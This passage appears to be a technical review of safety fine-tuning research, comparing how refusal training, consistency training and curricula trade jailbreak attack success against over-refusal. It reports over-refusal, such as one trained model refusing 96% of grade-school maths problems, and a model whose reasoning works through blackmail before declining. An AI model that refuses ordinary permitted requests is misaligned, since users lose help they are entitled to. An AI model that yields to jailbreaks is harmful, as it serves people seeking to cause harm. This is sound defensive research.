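The matched prompts prevented over-refusal far better than Alpaca did, with about 1% as much data. But the model from the Alpaca run refused 96% of grade-school mathematics problems, a failure so severe that the run may not show how well generic benign data can work. The model trained with matched prompts also gave more harmful responses, much as mixing led the Llama models to do. When Xue and colleagues replaced the matched prompts with looser rewrites, refusals of the general questions rose to 55–60% and ASR fell to about 4%.

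### Is mixed training strictly better?

The mixed 8B model refuses 49.0% of adversarial benign prompts, compared with 83.8% for the purely trained 8B model, but its attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak is higher, at 5.1% compared with 2.1%. Gupta and colleagues describe the mixed models' trade-offs between ASR and over-refusal as "strictly better" than those of any purely trained model. The mixed models don't meet the usual definition of that term, which requires being at least as good on both measures and better on one, because their ASR on WildJailbreak is higher.

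The mixed models may still be the more sensible choice. On the 8B model, going from no training to mixed training adds about 4 points of refusals for each point of ASR removed, while going from mixed to pure training adds nearly 12. The corresponding figures for the 3B model are about 3 and 10.

A tougher baseline for mixed training is to send each prompt at random to either the untrained model or the purely trained one. To match the mixed 8B model's WildJailbreak ASR of 5.1%, a developer would send 68% of prompts to the purely trained model. This combination would refuse about 64% of adversarial benign prompts, compared with 49% for the mixed model. On the 3B model, the figures are 81% and 66%. So mixed training does better on this dataset than choosing randomly between the two models.

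On WildGuardMix, the mixed model does not outperform the random combination. At 8B, the random combination would match the mixed model's attack success rate of 2.9% while refusing only about 26% of adversarial benign prompts, compared with 51% for the mixed model. At 3B, the two approaches are about equal, at 74% and 73%.

On WildGuardMix, the untrained 8B model has an ASR of 3.2%. Hard-Mixed training lowered it only to 2.9%, and Random-Mixed training raised it to 4.4%. Gupta and colleagues are therefore wrong about this benchmark when they write that all three safety benchmarks remain "well below the base model" after mixing.

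These differences are too small to show that mixing helped or hurt. The percentages fit a test set of about 340 prompts, which would mean 11 harmful responses from the untrained model, 10 from Hard-Mixed and 15 from Random-Mixed. The longer control run gave 5.0%, or about 17 harmful responses, so Hard-Mixed's advantage over the control is larger than its advantage over the untrained model. A developer who cared mainly about prompts like those in WildGuardMix would have seen no measurable gain in safety from mixed training, while the 8B model's refusals of adversarial benign prompts more than doubled.

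### Consistency training

Consistency training also uses the model's own responses as targets, but takes them from a different prompt. It trains the model to respond to a jailbreak as it would to the same request without the disguise. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested this on Google's Gemma and Gemini models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*.

In one study, researchers wrapped plain harmful requests in several jailbreaks each. They kept the pairs where the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. Their main method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train the model to answer the wrapped request with the refusal it gave to the plain one.

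This filter is a rough form of hard-example mining. If the model answers each wrapped prompt once and refuses the plain version, the chance that a prompt passes equals the rate at which it produces harmful responses. A prompt with 50 harmful responses in 64 would pass 78% of the time, and one with 6 in 64 only 9%. Because the safe response comes from the plain request, the method can also use jailbreaks that always succeed, which Gupta and colleagues have to discard.

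A second method, activation consistency training (ACT), adjusts the model so that its internal activations on the jailbreak match those on the plain request, over the ending that the two prompts share. It does not train on responses.

| Model and method | ClearHarm, ASR | WildGuardMix, ASR | WildJailbreak adversarial benign, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, untrained | 71.3% | 44.4% | 6.7% |
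| Gemma 2 27B, BCT | 3.5% | 17.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B, ACT | 13.5% | 24.6% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, untrained | 76.4% | 55.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, BCT | 11.0% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, ACT | 56.3% | 38.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, untrained | 67.8% | 47.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 4.8% |

The ASR figures are not comparable with those for the Llama models, even on datasets with the same name, because Irpan and colleagues added jailbreaks to the test prompts.

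BCT caused some over-refusal, especially on Gemini, where refusals of XSTest (harmless questions that sound dangerous) also rose from 10.5% to 22.1%. But the increases are much smaller than the 61 and 76 points from pure training on the Llama models, although BCT used no benign data either. Tuning may explain part of the difference, since Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates and picked the one that best balanced safety with answering benign prompts, whereas the workshop paper lists only one. The BCT models are also much larger. The benign test has only 105 prompts, so Gemini's 26.9% could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 36%.

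ACT barely changed how often models refused adversarial benign prompts, but it was much less effective against jailbreaks on Gemma 3 and Gemini.

The results are mixed on whether a model's own responses make better targets than another model's. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on refusals from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, it refused 12.5% of the adversarial benign prompts, less than half as many as when it was trained on its own refusals. However, attacks succeeded more often on both safety tests. Gemma 3 27B had a higher over-refusal rate when trained on the older model's refusals (30.1%) than on its own (10.6%).

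They expect that adding suitable benign examples would fix the over-refusal, but the mixed results on the Llama models suggest that this may fix only part of the problem.

In BCT, the targets stay fixed while the model changes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, train on new responses at every step instead. The model being trained sees the jailbreak $\tilde{x}$ and writes a response $y$. A frozen copy of the original model sees only the plain request $x$, and training lowers the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for each token,

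$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $\pi_T$ the frozen copy. If the trained model opens with "Sure" with probability 0.6, while the frozen copy would do so with probability 0.01, the difference is about 4.1 and training makes that opening less likely.

Han and colleagues used only 100 harmful requests for training and 100 for testing. Across three models, the attack success rate of ordinary jailbreaks fell from 32–38% to at most 1% with the new method and at most 4% with BCT. They then trained an attacker model against each defended model. Against models trained with BCT, the attacker succeeded on about 12% of held-out requests for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% for the new method.

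On a third model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, BCT resisted the attacker but caused significantly more over-refusal, and accuracy fell below 10% on tests of science questions, mathematics and following instructions. The new method preserved much more of these abilities. Any supervised fine-tuning on refusals could produce a low ASR while severely damaging the model. Gupta and colleagues report no tests of such abilities, so it's unknown whether their training made the Llama models worse at anything besides answering harmless prompts.

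### Other attempts to reduce over-refusal

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, studied how the choice of benign data affects over-refusal. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. Training only on refusals cut unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks from 26.3% to 0.1%, but raised refusals on XSTest from 2% to 74%. So the same side effect appears with a different model and with prompts not selected for difficulty.

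They added about 5,000 benign prompts to some 32,000 harmful ones. For the benign prompts, the loss penalizes any departure from the original model's token probabilities, whereas Gupta and colleagues train the model to reproduce one particular response. The XSTest refusal rate was 15.2% with responses from an outside dataset and 5.2% with the model's own responses, checked by WildGuard, though unsafe responses increased slightly. The improvement could come from using the model's own responses or from checking them, since both changed at once.

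López-Ávila and colleagues also built pairs of similar prompts on the same political topic, one asking for manipulation and the other for something harmless. When they added about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data, refusals in new pairs fell from 32.9% to 4.2% for harmless prompts and only from 91.9% to 87.7% for harmful ones. This is a much better trade-off than mixing achieved on the Llama models, although using the same procedure to generate the training and test pairs made the test easier.

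The results suggest that the content of the benign data matters more than a 1:1 ratio. Benign prompts made up only about 13% of the data in the comparison of response sources, compared with half in the workshop paper. But the tests also differ. XSTest consists of short, direct questions, and the untrained Qwen3-8B refused only 2% of them, while the untrained Llama models refused 14–22% of the adversarial benign prompts.

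Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, change the training method instead. They argue that models that write out their reasoning before answering often decide to refuse without seriously considering what a prompt means. They use GRPO to train such a model, SEAR-1.5B, with separate rewards for its reasoning and its final answer on harmful prompts. The reasoning gets a higher reward for exploring harmful ideas, up to a limit, and the final answer gets a higher reward for being safe. Half of the training prompts are harmless, and the model gets a reward for being helpful on these.

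They score each model by the quadratic mean of two rates,

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2 + c^2}{2}},$$

where $s$ is the share of attacks that the model resists and $c$ the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that it doesn't refuse. SEAR-1.5B scored 0.930. The same starting model scored 0.892 after training with a reward for the answer alone, and 0.910 when a single combined reward covered both the reasoning and the answer. TARS-7B, an earlier safety-trained model several times its size, scored 0.909.

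The quadratic mean is a lenient measure of balance. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, slightly more than one that resisted 70% of attacks and answered 70% of harmless prompts. The gain of 0.02 over the combined reward is also small, and Kim and Kumar give no error bars for it, although each of the two models is an average of four training runs. Letting users read the reasoning adds a further risk. In one example from the paper, the model works through how to blackmail someone before it declines to help.

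## Do the hardest prompts work better than a random selection?

In mixed training, the hardest half of the pool lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak by about 3 points more than a random half did. The models' refusal rate on adversarially framed benign prompts was also 11 to 19 points higher. In pure training, the choice of half made much less difference. It remains unclear whether picking the hardest prompts makes a model better or only more cautious.

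### What the two runs have in common

The two runs use the same target responses and, in mixed training, the same benign prompts, so they can differ only in which harmful prompts they have covered and in what order.

The hardest half and a random half also overlap. A random half of the 8B model's pool should contain about 600 of the 1,194 hardest prompts, so it replaces roughly 600 hard prompts with easy ones. The average harmful rate is about 38% in the hardest half and 21% in a random half.

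Both halves come from the eligible pool, which excludes prompts that never failed in 64 tries. The comparison therefore tests the ranking but not the earlier filter. Gupta and colleagues did not train on a random sample of all 5,000 prompts, so their results don't show what a developer gains from sampling the model's responses at all.

They read the results at 50% of the pool because they consider the remaining prompts too easy to be useful. They chose this cutoff after seeing the harmful rates, but argue that it depends only on the shape of the distribution. Choosing it this way is less of a problem than choosing it by test results. But the cutoff also determines how much the two runs differ. At 25% of the pool, the Hard run would have covered prompts with an average harmful rate of about 58%, while at 100% both runs would have covered the same prompts. Results at several cutoffs would show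 whether the gap between the runs shrinks as expected when the cutoff rises.

### The results and their margins of error

The sizes of the test sets determine how precise the results are. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes a WildJailbreak test set with 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts. Its main text gives 250 adversarial benign prompts, but its appendix gives 210. The reported refusal rates suggest 210, which also fits the roughly 2,210 rows that AI2, the institute behind the dataset, lists on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports 341 adversarial harmful, 455 adversarial benign and 490 plain benign test prompts for WildGuardMix.

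Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for such comparisons. If two models have rates $p_A$ and $p_B$ on $n$ prompts each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}},$$

and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For rates of 5.1% and 7.9% on 2,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.78 points, so the difference of 2.8 points has an interval from 1.3 to 4.3. The table applies the formula to the main results. A negative difference means that the hardest half had the lower rate.

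| Test | Training | Hardest half | Random half | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, ASR | Pure, 8B | 2.1% | 3.1% | −1.0 (−2.0 to 0.0) |
| | Pure, 3B | 1.1% | 0.9% | +0.2 (−0.4 to 0.8) |
| | Mixed, 8B | 5.1% | 7.9% | −2.8 (−4.3 to −1.3) |
| | Mixed, 3B | 3.4% | 6.8% | −3.4 (−4.8 to −2.0) |
| WildJailbreak adversarial benign, refused | Pure, 8B | 83.8% | 78.6% | +5.2 (−2 to 13) |
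| | Pure, 3B | 90.0% | 91.4% | −1.4 (−7 to 4) |
| | Mixed, 8B | 49.0% | 30.0% | +19.0 (10 to 28) |
| | Mixed, 3B | 66.2% | 52.4% | +13.8 (5 to 23) |
| WildGuardMix adversarial benign, refused | Pure, 8B | 80.4% | 74.3% | +6.1 (1 to 12) |
| | Pure, 3B | 94.1% | 92.3% | +1.8 (−2 to 5) |
| | Mixed, 8B | 51.2% | 39.8% | +11.4 (5 to 18) |
| | Mixed, 3B | 72.5% | 54.5% | +18.0 (12 to 24) |

In pure training, both halves bring the ASR so close to zero that selection can barely improve it. Mixed training leaves more room for improvement, and the hardest half cuts the remaining ASR by 35% on the 8B model and by 50% on the 3B model.

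With mixed training, the ASR on WildGuardMix differs in the same direction, but the counts are again tiny, with 6 harmful responses against 13 on the 3B model. Refusals of plain benign prompts show no consistent pattern. With mixed training, the hardest half leads to fewer refusals on the 8B model (14.3% against 16.7%) but more on the 3B model (19.0% against 13.7%).

The intervals for WildJailbreak's ASR are probably too narrow. Jiang and colleagues built the 2,000 harmful test prompts from about 200 standard requests in the HarmBench benchmark, so each request appears about ten times in different disguises. Ten versions of one request carry less information than ten unrelated prompts. Miller finds that allowing for such clusters multiplied the standard error by 1.88 on a mathematics test with ten versions of each question. With the same factor here, the 8B interval would run from −5.7 to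 0.1 and the 3B interval from −6.0 to −0.8.

Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would narrow the intervals again, because models that start from the same weights tend to fail on the same prompts. If the two models' outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the original 8B interval would shrink to between −3.9 and −1.7. The comparison requires each model's result on each prompt, which the workshop paper doesn't report.

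### One training run each

None of these intervals allows for chance in the training itself. A new seed could change both the random half and its order.

Other studies suggest that variation between training runs matters for gaps of about 3 points. *DACE* (2026), which trains an attacking and a defending model against each other, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three seeds. The standard deviation of the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 0.70 points for its own method and 1.55 for an earlier one, MAGIC. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation $\sqrt 2$ times as large, or about 1.0 and 2.2 points. A gap of 2.8 points would be convincing if the standard deviation were 1.0, but could easily be due to chance if it were 2.2.

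Gupta and colleagues found a gap in the same direction on two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The gap averages 3.1 points. If seeds and test prompts vary independently, that is about 3.6 standard errors from zero using the smaller estimate of seed variation and 1.9 using the larger. Neither estimate comes from LoRA training on these Llama models, so these results are only a rough guide.

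*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found wider variation after fine-tuning models on ordinary instruction data. In the most extreme case, five versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in their seed had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the post-training seed changed only the order of the training examples, yet it accounted for about 19% of the variation in how often the 150 models failed to refuse jailbreaks.

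The refusal gaps of 11 to 19 points are harder to attribute to chance because they appear on both models and both test sets. However, the test sets are not fully independent, since the same automatic method generated the prompts for both.

### A better trade-off or only a different one?

A more cautious model usually has a lower ASR but refuses more harmless prompts. So the mixed results could mean that training on the hardest half moves a model along the usual trade-off in safety training. To improve the trade-off, selection would have to produce fewer refusals of harmless prompts at the same ASR, or a lower ASR at the same refusal rate.

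The table below adds Random-Mixed to the earlier comparison of refusals gained per point of ASR removed. It uses WildJailbreak and lists the models from least to most cautious.

| Step | Extra refusals per point of ASR removed, 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained to Random-Mixed | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Random-Mixed to Hard-Mixed | 6.8 | 4.1 |
| Hard-Mixed to pure training on the hardest half | 11.6 | 10.3 |

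Each further gain in safety involves a larger trade-off than the last, as it would if all four models lay on a single curve. The figures therefore fit the view that selection only moves the model along that curve.

There is also weak evidence that the hardest prompts work better than a random selection. The baseline that sends each prompt to one of two models at random can also use the pure and mixed models trained on random halves. To match Hard-Mixed's ASR of 5.1% on the 8B model, it would have to send 58% of prompts to the pure model. It would then refuse about 58% of WildJailbreak's adversarial benign prompts, compared with 49% for Hard-Mixed. On the 3B model, the refusal rates are 75% and 66%. On WildGuardMix, Hard-Mixed's advantage is only 2 to 3 points.

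But the margin of error on the 9-point advantage is about 14 points for the 8B model and 10 for the 3B model, before counting any variation between seeds. Sending prompts to two models at random is also an easy baseline to beat. At the same ASR, Random-Mixed's refusal rate on adversarial benign prompts is about 15 points lower than that of a random combination of the untrained model and the one trained purely on a random half. A model trained on a random half with somewhat less benign data might beat the baseline by as much, and so match Hard-Mixed on both measures.

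Gupta and colleagues tested only a 1:1 mixture, so the effect of other ratios is unknown. Benign data strongly affected both rates in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, so changing its share could matter here too.

A fair test would train on the hardest half and the random half at several ratios of benign to harmful prompts, such as 1:4, 1:2 and 1:1, and plot refusals against ASR for each half. Selection improves the trade-off if the curve for the hardest half shows fewer refusals at the same ASR. If the two curves coincide, a developer could skip the ranking and adjust the benign share instead, which takes much less compute than sampling 64 responses to every prompt. The random half would still need some sampling to find eligible prompts and safe targets.

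### Order and the learning rate

The Hard and Random runs differ in the order of their prompts as well as in which prompts they cover. The Hard run trains on the hardest prompts while the learning rate is still high, whereas the Random run trains on hard and easy prompts at the same average learning rate. A gap between the runs at the halfway point could therefore come from which prompts each had covered, the extra weight on the hardest prompts, or the order itself.

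The learning rate follows a cosine schedule, rising to its peak over the first 3% of the steps and then falling slowly towards zero. Both runs have used the same total learning rate by the halfway point, so neither has trained more than the other.

The extra weight on the hardest prompts is small. Weighting each prompt in the hardest half of the 8B pool by its learning rate raises the average harmful rate only from about 38% to 40%, partly because the first 70 or so prompts, the hardest of all, fall in the warm-up period, when the learning rate is still low. The difference in content is much larger, since the average harmful rate in a random half is 21%. The order could still matter in other ways. At the halfway point, for instance, the Hard run has just finished a stretch of prompts that fail only 6 to 12 times in 64, while the Random run has just seen a mixture.

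Comparing the runs at the end of the pool would isolate the effect of order, since both would then have covered the same prompts with the same targets. The learning rate would make a bigger difference at that point. About 81% of the total learning rate falls in the first half of the schedule, so the Hard run would give the hardest half of the prompts about four times as much weight as the easier half. Gupta and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 prompts, so they may be able to make this comparison without retraining.

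Studies of pretraining have run into similar problems. *Puro-2B* (2026) trains on its best data last, and notes that a falling learning rate then leaves only small updates for that data. It therefore continues training at a constant rate and averages several late checkpoints. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), adding more carefully chosen data over the last 10% of training helped when the learning rate stayed constant until that point. Under a cosine schedule, the same change made the score slightly worse, possibly because the learning rate was by then too low for the model to adapt.

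Gaps between orderings can also be temporary. *Confusion-Aware Transfer Teacher Curriculum Learning Framework* (2026) compared a run ordered by difficulty with a baseline that received data at the same pace but without the ordering. After 20% of the data, the ordered run had an accuracy of 69.8% and the baseline 61.1%, and the gap narrowed as both approached the full dataset. If the mixed Llama models followed the same pattern, the 3-point gap in ASR would shrink by the time they had trained on the whole pool.

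A developer could isolate the effect of selection by shuffling the hardest half and training on it with a complete schedule, then doing the same with a random half. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) ran a similar test in pretraining. It took the data that three ordered runs had used up to their best checkpoint, shuffled it and trained again. The shuffled runs beat a baseline trained on all the data in random order, so selection helped, but the ordered runs did better still. Selection and ordering could both have contributed to the Llama results too.

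### Why does the hardest half cause more refusals?

Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on only the hardest prompts pushes the model towards refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, whereas the broader random half teaches it to make finer distinctions. They add that neither model shows this pattern in pure training, but the 8B model does in their own figures, where the hardest half again gave a lower ASR and 5 to 6 points more refusals. On the 3B model, both halves produced refusal rates near or above 90%, which leaves little room for a difference.

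A simpler explanation is that harder prompts push the model more strongly towards refusing. By the gradient argument above, a safe response to a prompt from the hardest half has about 1.8 times the effect of one from a random half. If that push also affects harmless prompts written in the same style, refusals would rise even if both models were equally good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

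A developer could test these explanations by measuring the probability that each model refuses each test prompt, then checking how often a harmful prompt gets a higher probability than a harmless one. If Random-Mixed makes finer distinctions between harmful and harmless prompts, this should happen more often with Random-Mixed than with Hard-Mixed. If Hard-Mixed is only more cautious, the two rates should be about equal, because a general shift towards refusing doesn't change the order of the prompts.

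Closely matched pairs, like those López-Ávila and colleagues built for political topics, would make this test more demanding. Pairs of jailbreak-style prompts would show whether a model responds to the request or to the style.

If this explanation is right and easier prompts teach finer distinctions, adding them to the hardest half should reduce refusals of harmless prompts without raising the ASR much, even though it adds safety training. The end-of-pool checkpoint of the Hard-Mixed run comes close to testing this, although the easier prompts come late in that run and produce only small updates.

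The target responses could also matter because they can include harmless answers that play along with the scenario. If such answers are more common for easy prompts, a random half would directly teach the model to engage with role-play, while the hardest half would mostly teach it to refuse. Counting the refusals among the target responses in each half would show whether the halves differ in this way.

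## Should training favour the hardest prompts, the easiest or those in between?

Curriculum learning starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones. Bengio and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009 and showed that this order can help a model converge better than random order does. Later studies found that it can also improve the finished model.

Gupta and colleagues do roughly the reverse. They start with the hardest prompts and report results before training reaches the easy ones, which in mixed training gave a lower ASR than a random half but more refusals of harmless prompts. Other safety studies begin with easy examples, pick prompts of moderate difficulty or give difficult prompts extra weight, and all report safer models. The studies also differ in training method and starting model, so their results may conflict less than they seem to.

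### A curriculum of preference pairs

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested an easy-to-hard curriculum with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as a reference point. For a prompt $x$ with a safe response $y^+$ and an unsafe response $y^-$, the loss is

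$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ was 0.1.

Kumar and colleagues drew their pairs from two public datasets and discarded most as unusable, keeping 10,931 of 92,840. In one dataset, 82% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because annotators had only marked which of two responses was safer. In the other, 87% of the rejected responses were safe. Without this filtering, many mislabelled pairs would probably have ranked as hard, since a model that responds safely looks wrong when a pair's labels are reversed.

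To score difficulty, they sampled one response $\hat{y}$ to each prompt from the model before training. A small encoder model turned this response and the pair's two responses into vectors $e$, and the score is the margin

$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^-}).$$

If the model's response has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe response and 0.5 to the unsafe one, the margin is 0.3 and the pair is fairly easy. If the similarities are swapped, the margin is −0.3 and the pair is hard.

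This score needs one response per prompt, whereas Gupta and colleagues needed 64 responses and three judges. It is also noisier. If 50 of a prompt's 64 responses are harmful, a single response sampled from them will be safe 22% of the time, and the prompt could then look easy. The encoder picks up similarities of topic and wording unrelated to safety. Kumar and colleagues did not compare the margin with the rate of harmful responses.

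They began with versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose safety training somebody had removed. Before any new training, these models gave harmful responses to 73–94% of the requests in three benchmarks. The full method, Staged-Competence, works as follows:

1. Sort the pairs from easiest to hardest and split them into three equal groups.
2. Train on the easiest group, starting with its easiest pairs and gradually adding harder ones.
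3. Make the current model the new reference model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the middle group, then train on the hardest group.

Within each group, a growing pool determines which pairs the model can train on. After $t$ of the group's $T$ training steps, the pool contains the easiest fraction

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1 - c_0^2)\,\tfrac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

of the group, with $c_0 = 0.01$. A quarter of the way through, that is about half of the group.

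Averaged over the three models and three seeds, harmful responses on the three benchmarks fell from 23.5% with standard DPO to 9.9% with the curriculum. The average success rate of five jailbreak attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. The benchmark prompts differed enough from the training prompts that a simple classifier could nearly always tell them apart. The improvement was largest for kinds of harm that were rare in training, such as malware. In categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, harmful responses fell from 29.7% to 7.5%.

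### How much of the gain comes from the order?

Kumar and colleagues also tested simpler methods that share parts with Staged-Competence. The table averages their results over the three models. The attack column covers the two attacks that have results for every method. One forces the model to continue from the start of a harmful response, and the other adds a computer-optimized string to the request.

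| Method | How pairs reach the model | Reference model | Harmful responses | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random order | Fixed | 23.5% | 34.6% |
| Sequential | Easy to hard | Fixed | 19.3% | 29.9% |
| Sqrt-Competence | One growing pool | Fixed | 13.9% | 23.9% |
| Curri-DPO | Three groups, random order within each | Updated | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| Staged-Competence | Three groups, growing pool within each | Updated | 9.9% | 15.7% |

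The Sequential run tests the effect of order most directly because it changes only the order. It lowered harmful responses by about 4 points on average, with some reduction for every model on every benchmark. On Qwen3-8B, the difference is within the variation between seeds.

The growing pool had a larger effect, but it changes how often the model sees each pair as well as when. Suppose that training draws pairs evenly from the pool, and let $d$ be a pair's rank, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. If time runs from 0 to 1 and the tiny constant $c_0$ is ignored, the pool covers a fraction $\sqrt{t}$ of the pairs at time $t$. A pair joins at $t = d^2$, and its number of draws, relative to the average pair, is

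$$\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{dt}{\sqrt{t}} = 2(1 - d).$$

Sqrt-Competence draws the easiest pairs twice as often as average and the hardest almost never. With a single pool, three quarters of its draws go to the easier half of the data, so it partly selects for easy examples, which is close to the opposite of training on the hardest half. Staged-Competence gives each group an equal share of training, so only about 58% of its draws go to the easier half.

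The single pool's advantage depends heavily on one model. On Qwen3-8B it cut harmful responses from 38.1% to 18.8%, but on Llama its rate was 18.3%, higher than the Sequential run's 16.5%.

Updating the reference model could help even without a curriculum. In DPO, the size of each pair's update is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. At the start, $\Delta$ is zero and this factor is 0.5. Once $\Delta$ reaches 30, the factor is 0.05 and the pair has little further effect. Replacing the reference model resets $\Delta$ to zero, so training can push the model further from where it began.

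Kumar and colleagues saw the model's preference for safe responses jump whenever a new stage began, and attributed the jumps to the harder examples. Updating the reference model could cause them even if the examples were grouped at random. Both methods that update the reference model also go through the groups from easy to hard, so the experiments don't separate the two effects. Training on three random groups with the same updates would separate them.

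Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a run from hard to easy. The results therefore show that easy-to-hard order can beat random order, but not that starting with the hardest pairs is worse. Sorting in either direction might help, for example by grouping similar pairs together during training.

### Over-refusal and models with safety training

The curriculum did not cause noticeable over-refusal, as the models refused at most 1.1% of XSTest prompts. But standard DPO also produced rates between 0% and 1.6%, so the order of the pairs does not explain the low refusal rates. XSTest is also an easier test than the adversarially framed benign prompts in the workshop paper. General abilities declined slightly, with scores on the knowledge test MMLU 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than with standard DPO.

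Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on the original releases of their three models, which still had their safety training. On SorryBench, the benchmark with the most room for improvement, the curriculum reduced harmful responses from 6.7% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the larger model in the workshop paper, and by 0.4 percentage points for Qwen and 1.8 for Yi. Each figure comes from one run, and there are no results for jailbreak attacks on these models. The large gains therefore apply to models that have to relearn refusal, and it is unclear how much a curriculum would help a model that already refuses plain requests but fails on jailbreaks.

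The curriculum's advantage may also depend on model size. In single runs on models without safety training, it grew on the three benchmarks from 1.6 points for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 13 points at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion.

Kumar and colleagues also found that the curriculum matched or beat standard DPO with 75% of the data. They removed pairs at random from each difficulty group, so this result doesn't show whether easy or hard pairs are more expendable. With 50% of the data, Llama still did better than with standard DPO, while Qwen did worse. On a separate set of about 45,000 pairs, Qwen did much better with the curriculum than with standard DPO, even with half the data.

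### Moderate difficulty for reinforcement learning

*SAVeR²* trains reasoning models with GRPO. After a short warm-up on 100 examples, the model writes several responses to each candidate prompt. Another language model scores these on whether the reasoning recognizes the danger, whether the response avoids harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. If $\bar{R}_i$ is the average combined reward for prompt $i$, the prompt's difficulty is

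$$d_i = 1 - \bar{R}_i.$$

This score depends on both harm and the quality of the reasoning, so a prompt can count as difficult because the model refuses without explaining the danger, even if none of its responses is harmful.

By default, the method drops the easiest tenth of the prompts and samples from the rest with weights

$$w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(d_i - d^*)^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

where $d^*$ is the target difficulty. The default target is the mean difficulty of the remaining prompts, and $s$ is their standard deviation. A prompt one standard deviation from the target has 61% of the maximum weight, and one two standard deviations away has 14%.

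With its default settings, *SAVeR²* mainly avoids very easy and very hard prompts, which produces a less sharply peaked set than the paper describes. If the difficulties follow a bell curve and the pool is large, the selection reduces their spread by only about 30%.

The evidence for the selection rule is a single training curve, in which the total reward stabilised with selected prompts but failed to converge with random ones. *SAVeR²* reports no safety scores for the random run, although it reports them for tests of other parts of the method. For example, removing the reward for avoiding harmful content lowered the share of safe responses on WildJailbreak from 98.4% to 66.4%. The selection rule also determines which mathematics and coding problems enter the training mix, so the random run may have differed in those as well.

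There is also no run on the hardest prompts, and none that only drops the easy ones. The result fits the earlier calculation that GRPO gives the most weight to prompts of middling difficulty, but skipping the easiest tenth could also explain it. *SAVeR²* trains with groups of four responses. With a yes-or-no reward, a prompt on which the model fails 10% of the time would produce four identical scores in 66% of groups, and those groups would provide no training signal. The graded rewards in *SAVeR²* make such ties less common.

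### Giving difficult prompts more weight

A developer can keep all the prompts and give some more weight, as the focal loss does in object detection, instead of selecting or ordering them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests this with DR-IRL, a method first called HAIR. The method trains reward models on examples of good refusals, then runs GRPO with each prompt's advantages multiplied by a hardness coefficient.

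Part of the coefficient depends on how much the model's response differs from a reference refusal. A language model splits both texts into short sentences. An encoder finds the closest match in the response for each sentence of the refusal, and the average similarity $W$ gives a difference of $\delta = 1 - W$. The prompt's weight is

$$\alpha^D = \frac{\sigma(\delta)}{\sigma(\bar\delta)},$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average difference in the same category of harm. The other part of the coefficient is one number for the whole category, so it doesn't distinguish between prompts within it.

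Cheng and colleagues are not entirely clear about which prompts they mean to favour. They write that a larger $\alpha^D$ indicates an easier prompt, but elsewhere they say that the method concentrates on the most challenging cases. The formula gives more weight to prompts where the model's response is less like a refusal, and these would usually count as hard.

However, the weights vary little. If $\delta$ ranges from 0 to 1, $\sigma(\delta)$ ranges only from 0.50 to 0.73, so the hardest prompt in a category counts at most about 1.5 times as much as the easiest. In the focal-loss example, the hard region kept a share of its loss 81 times as large as an easy region did.

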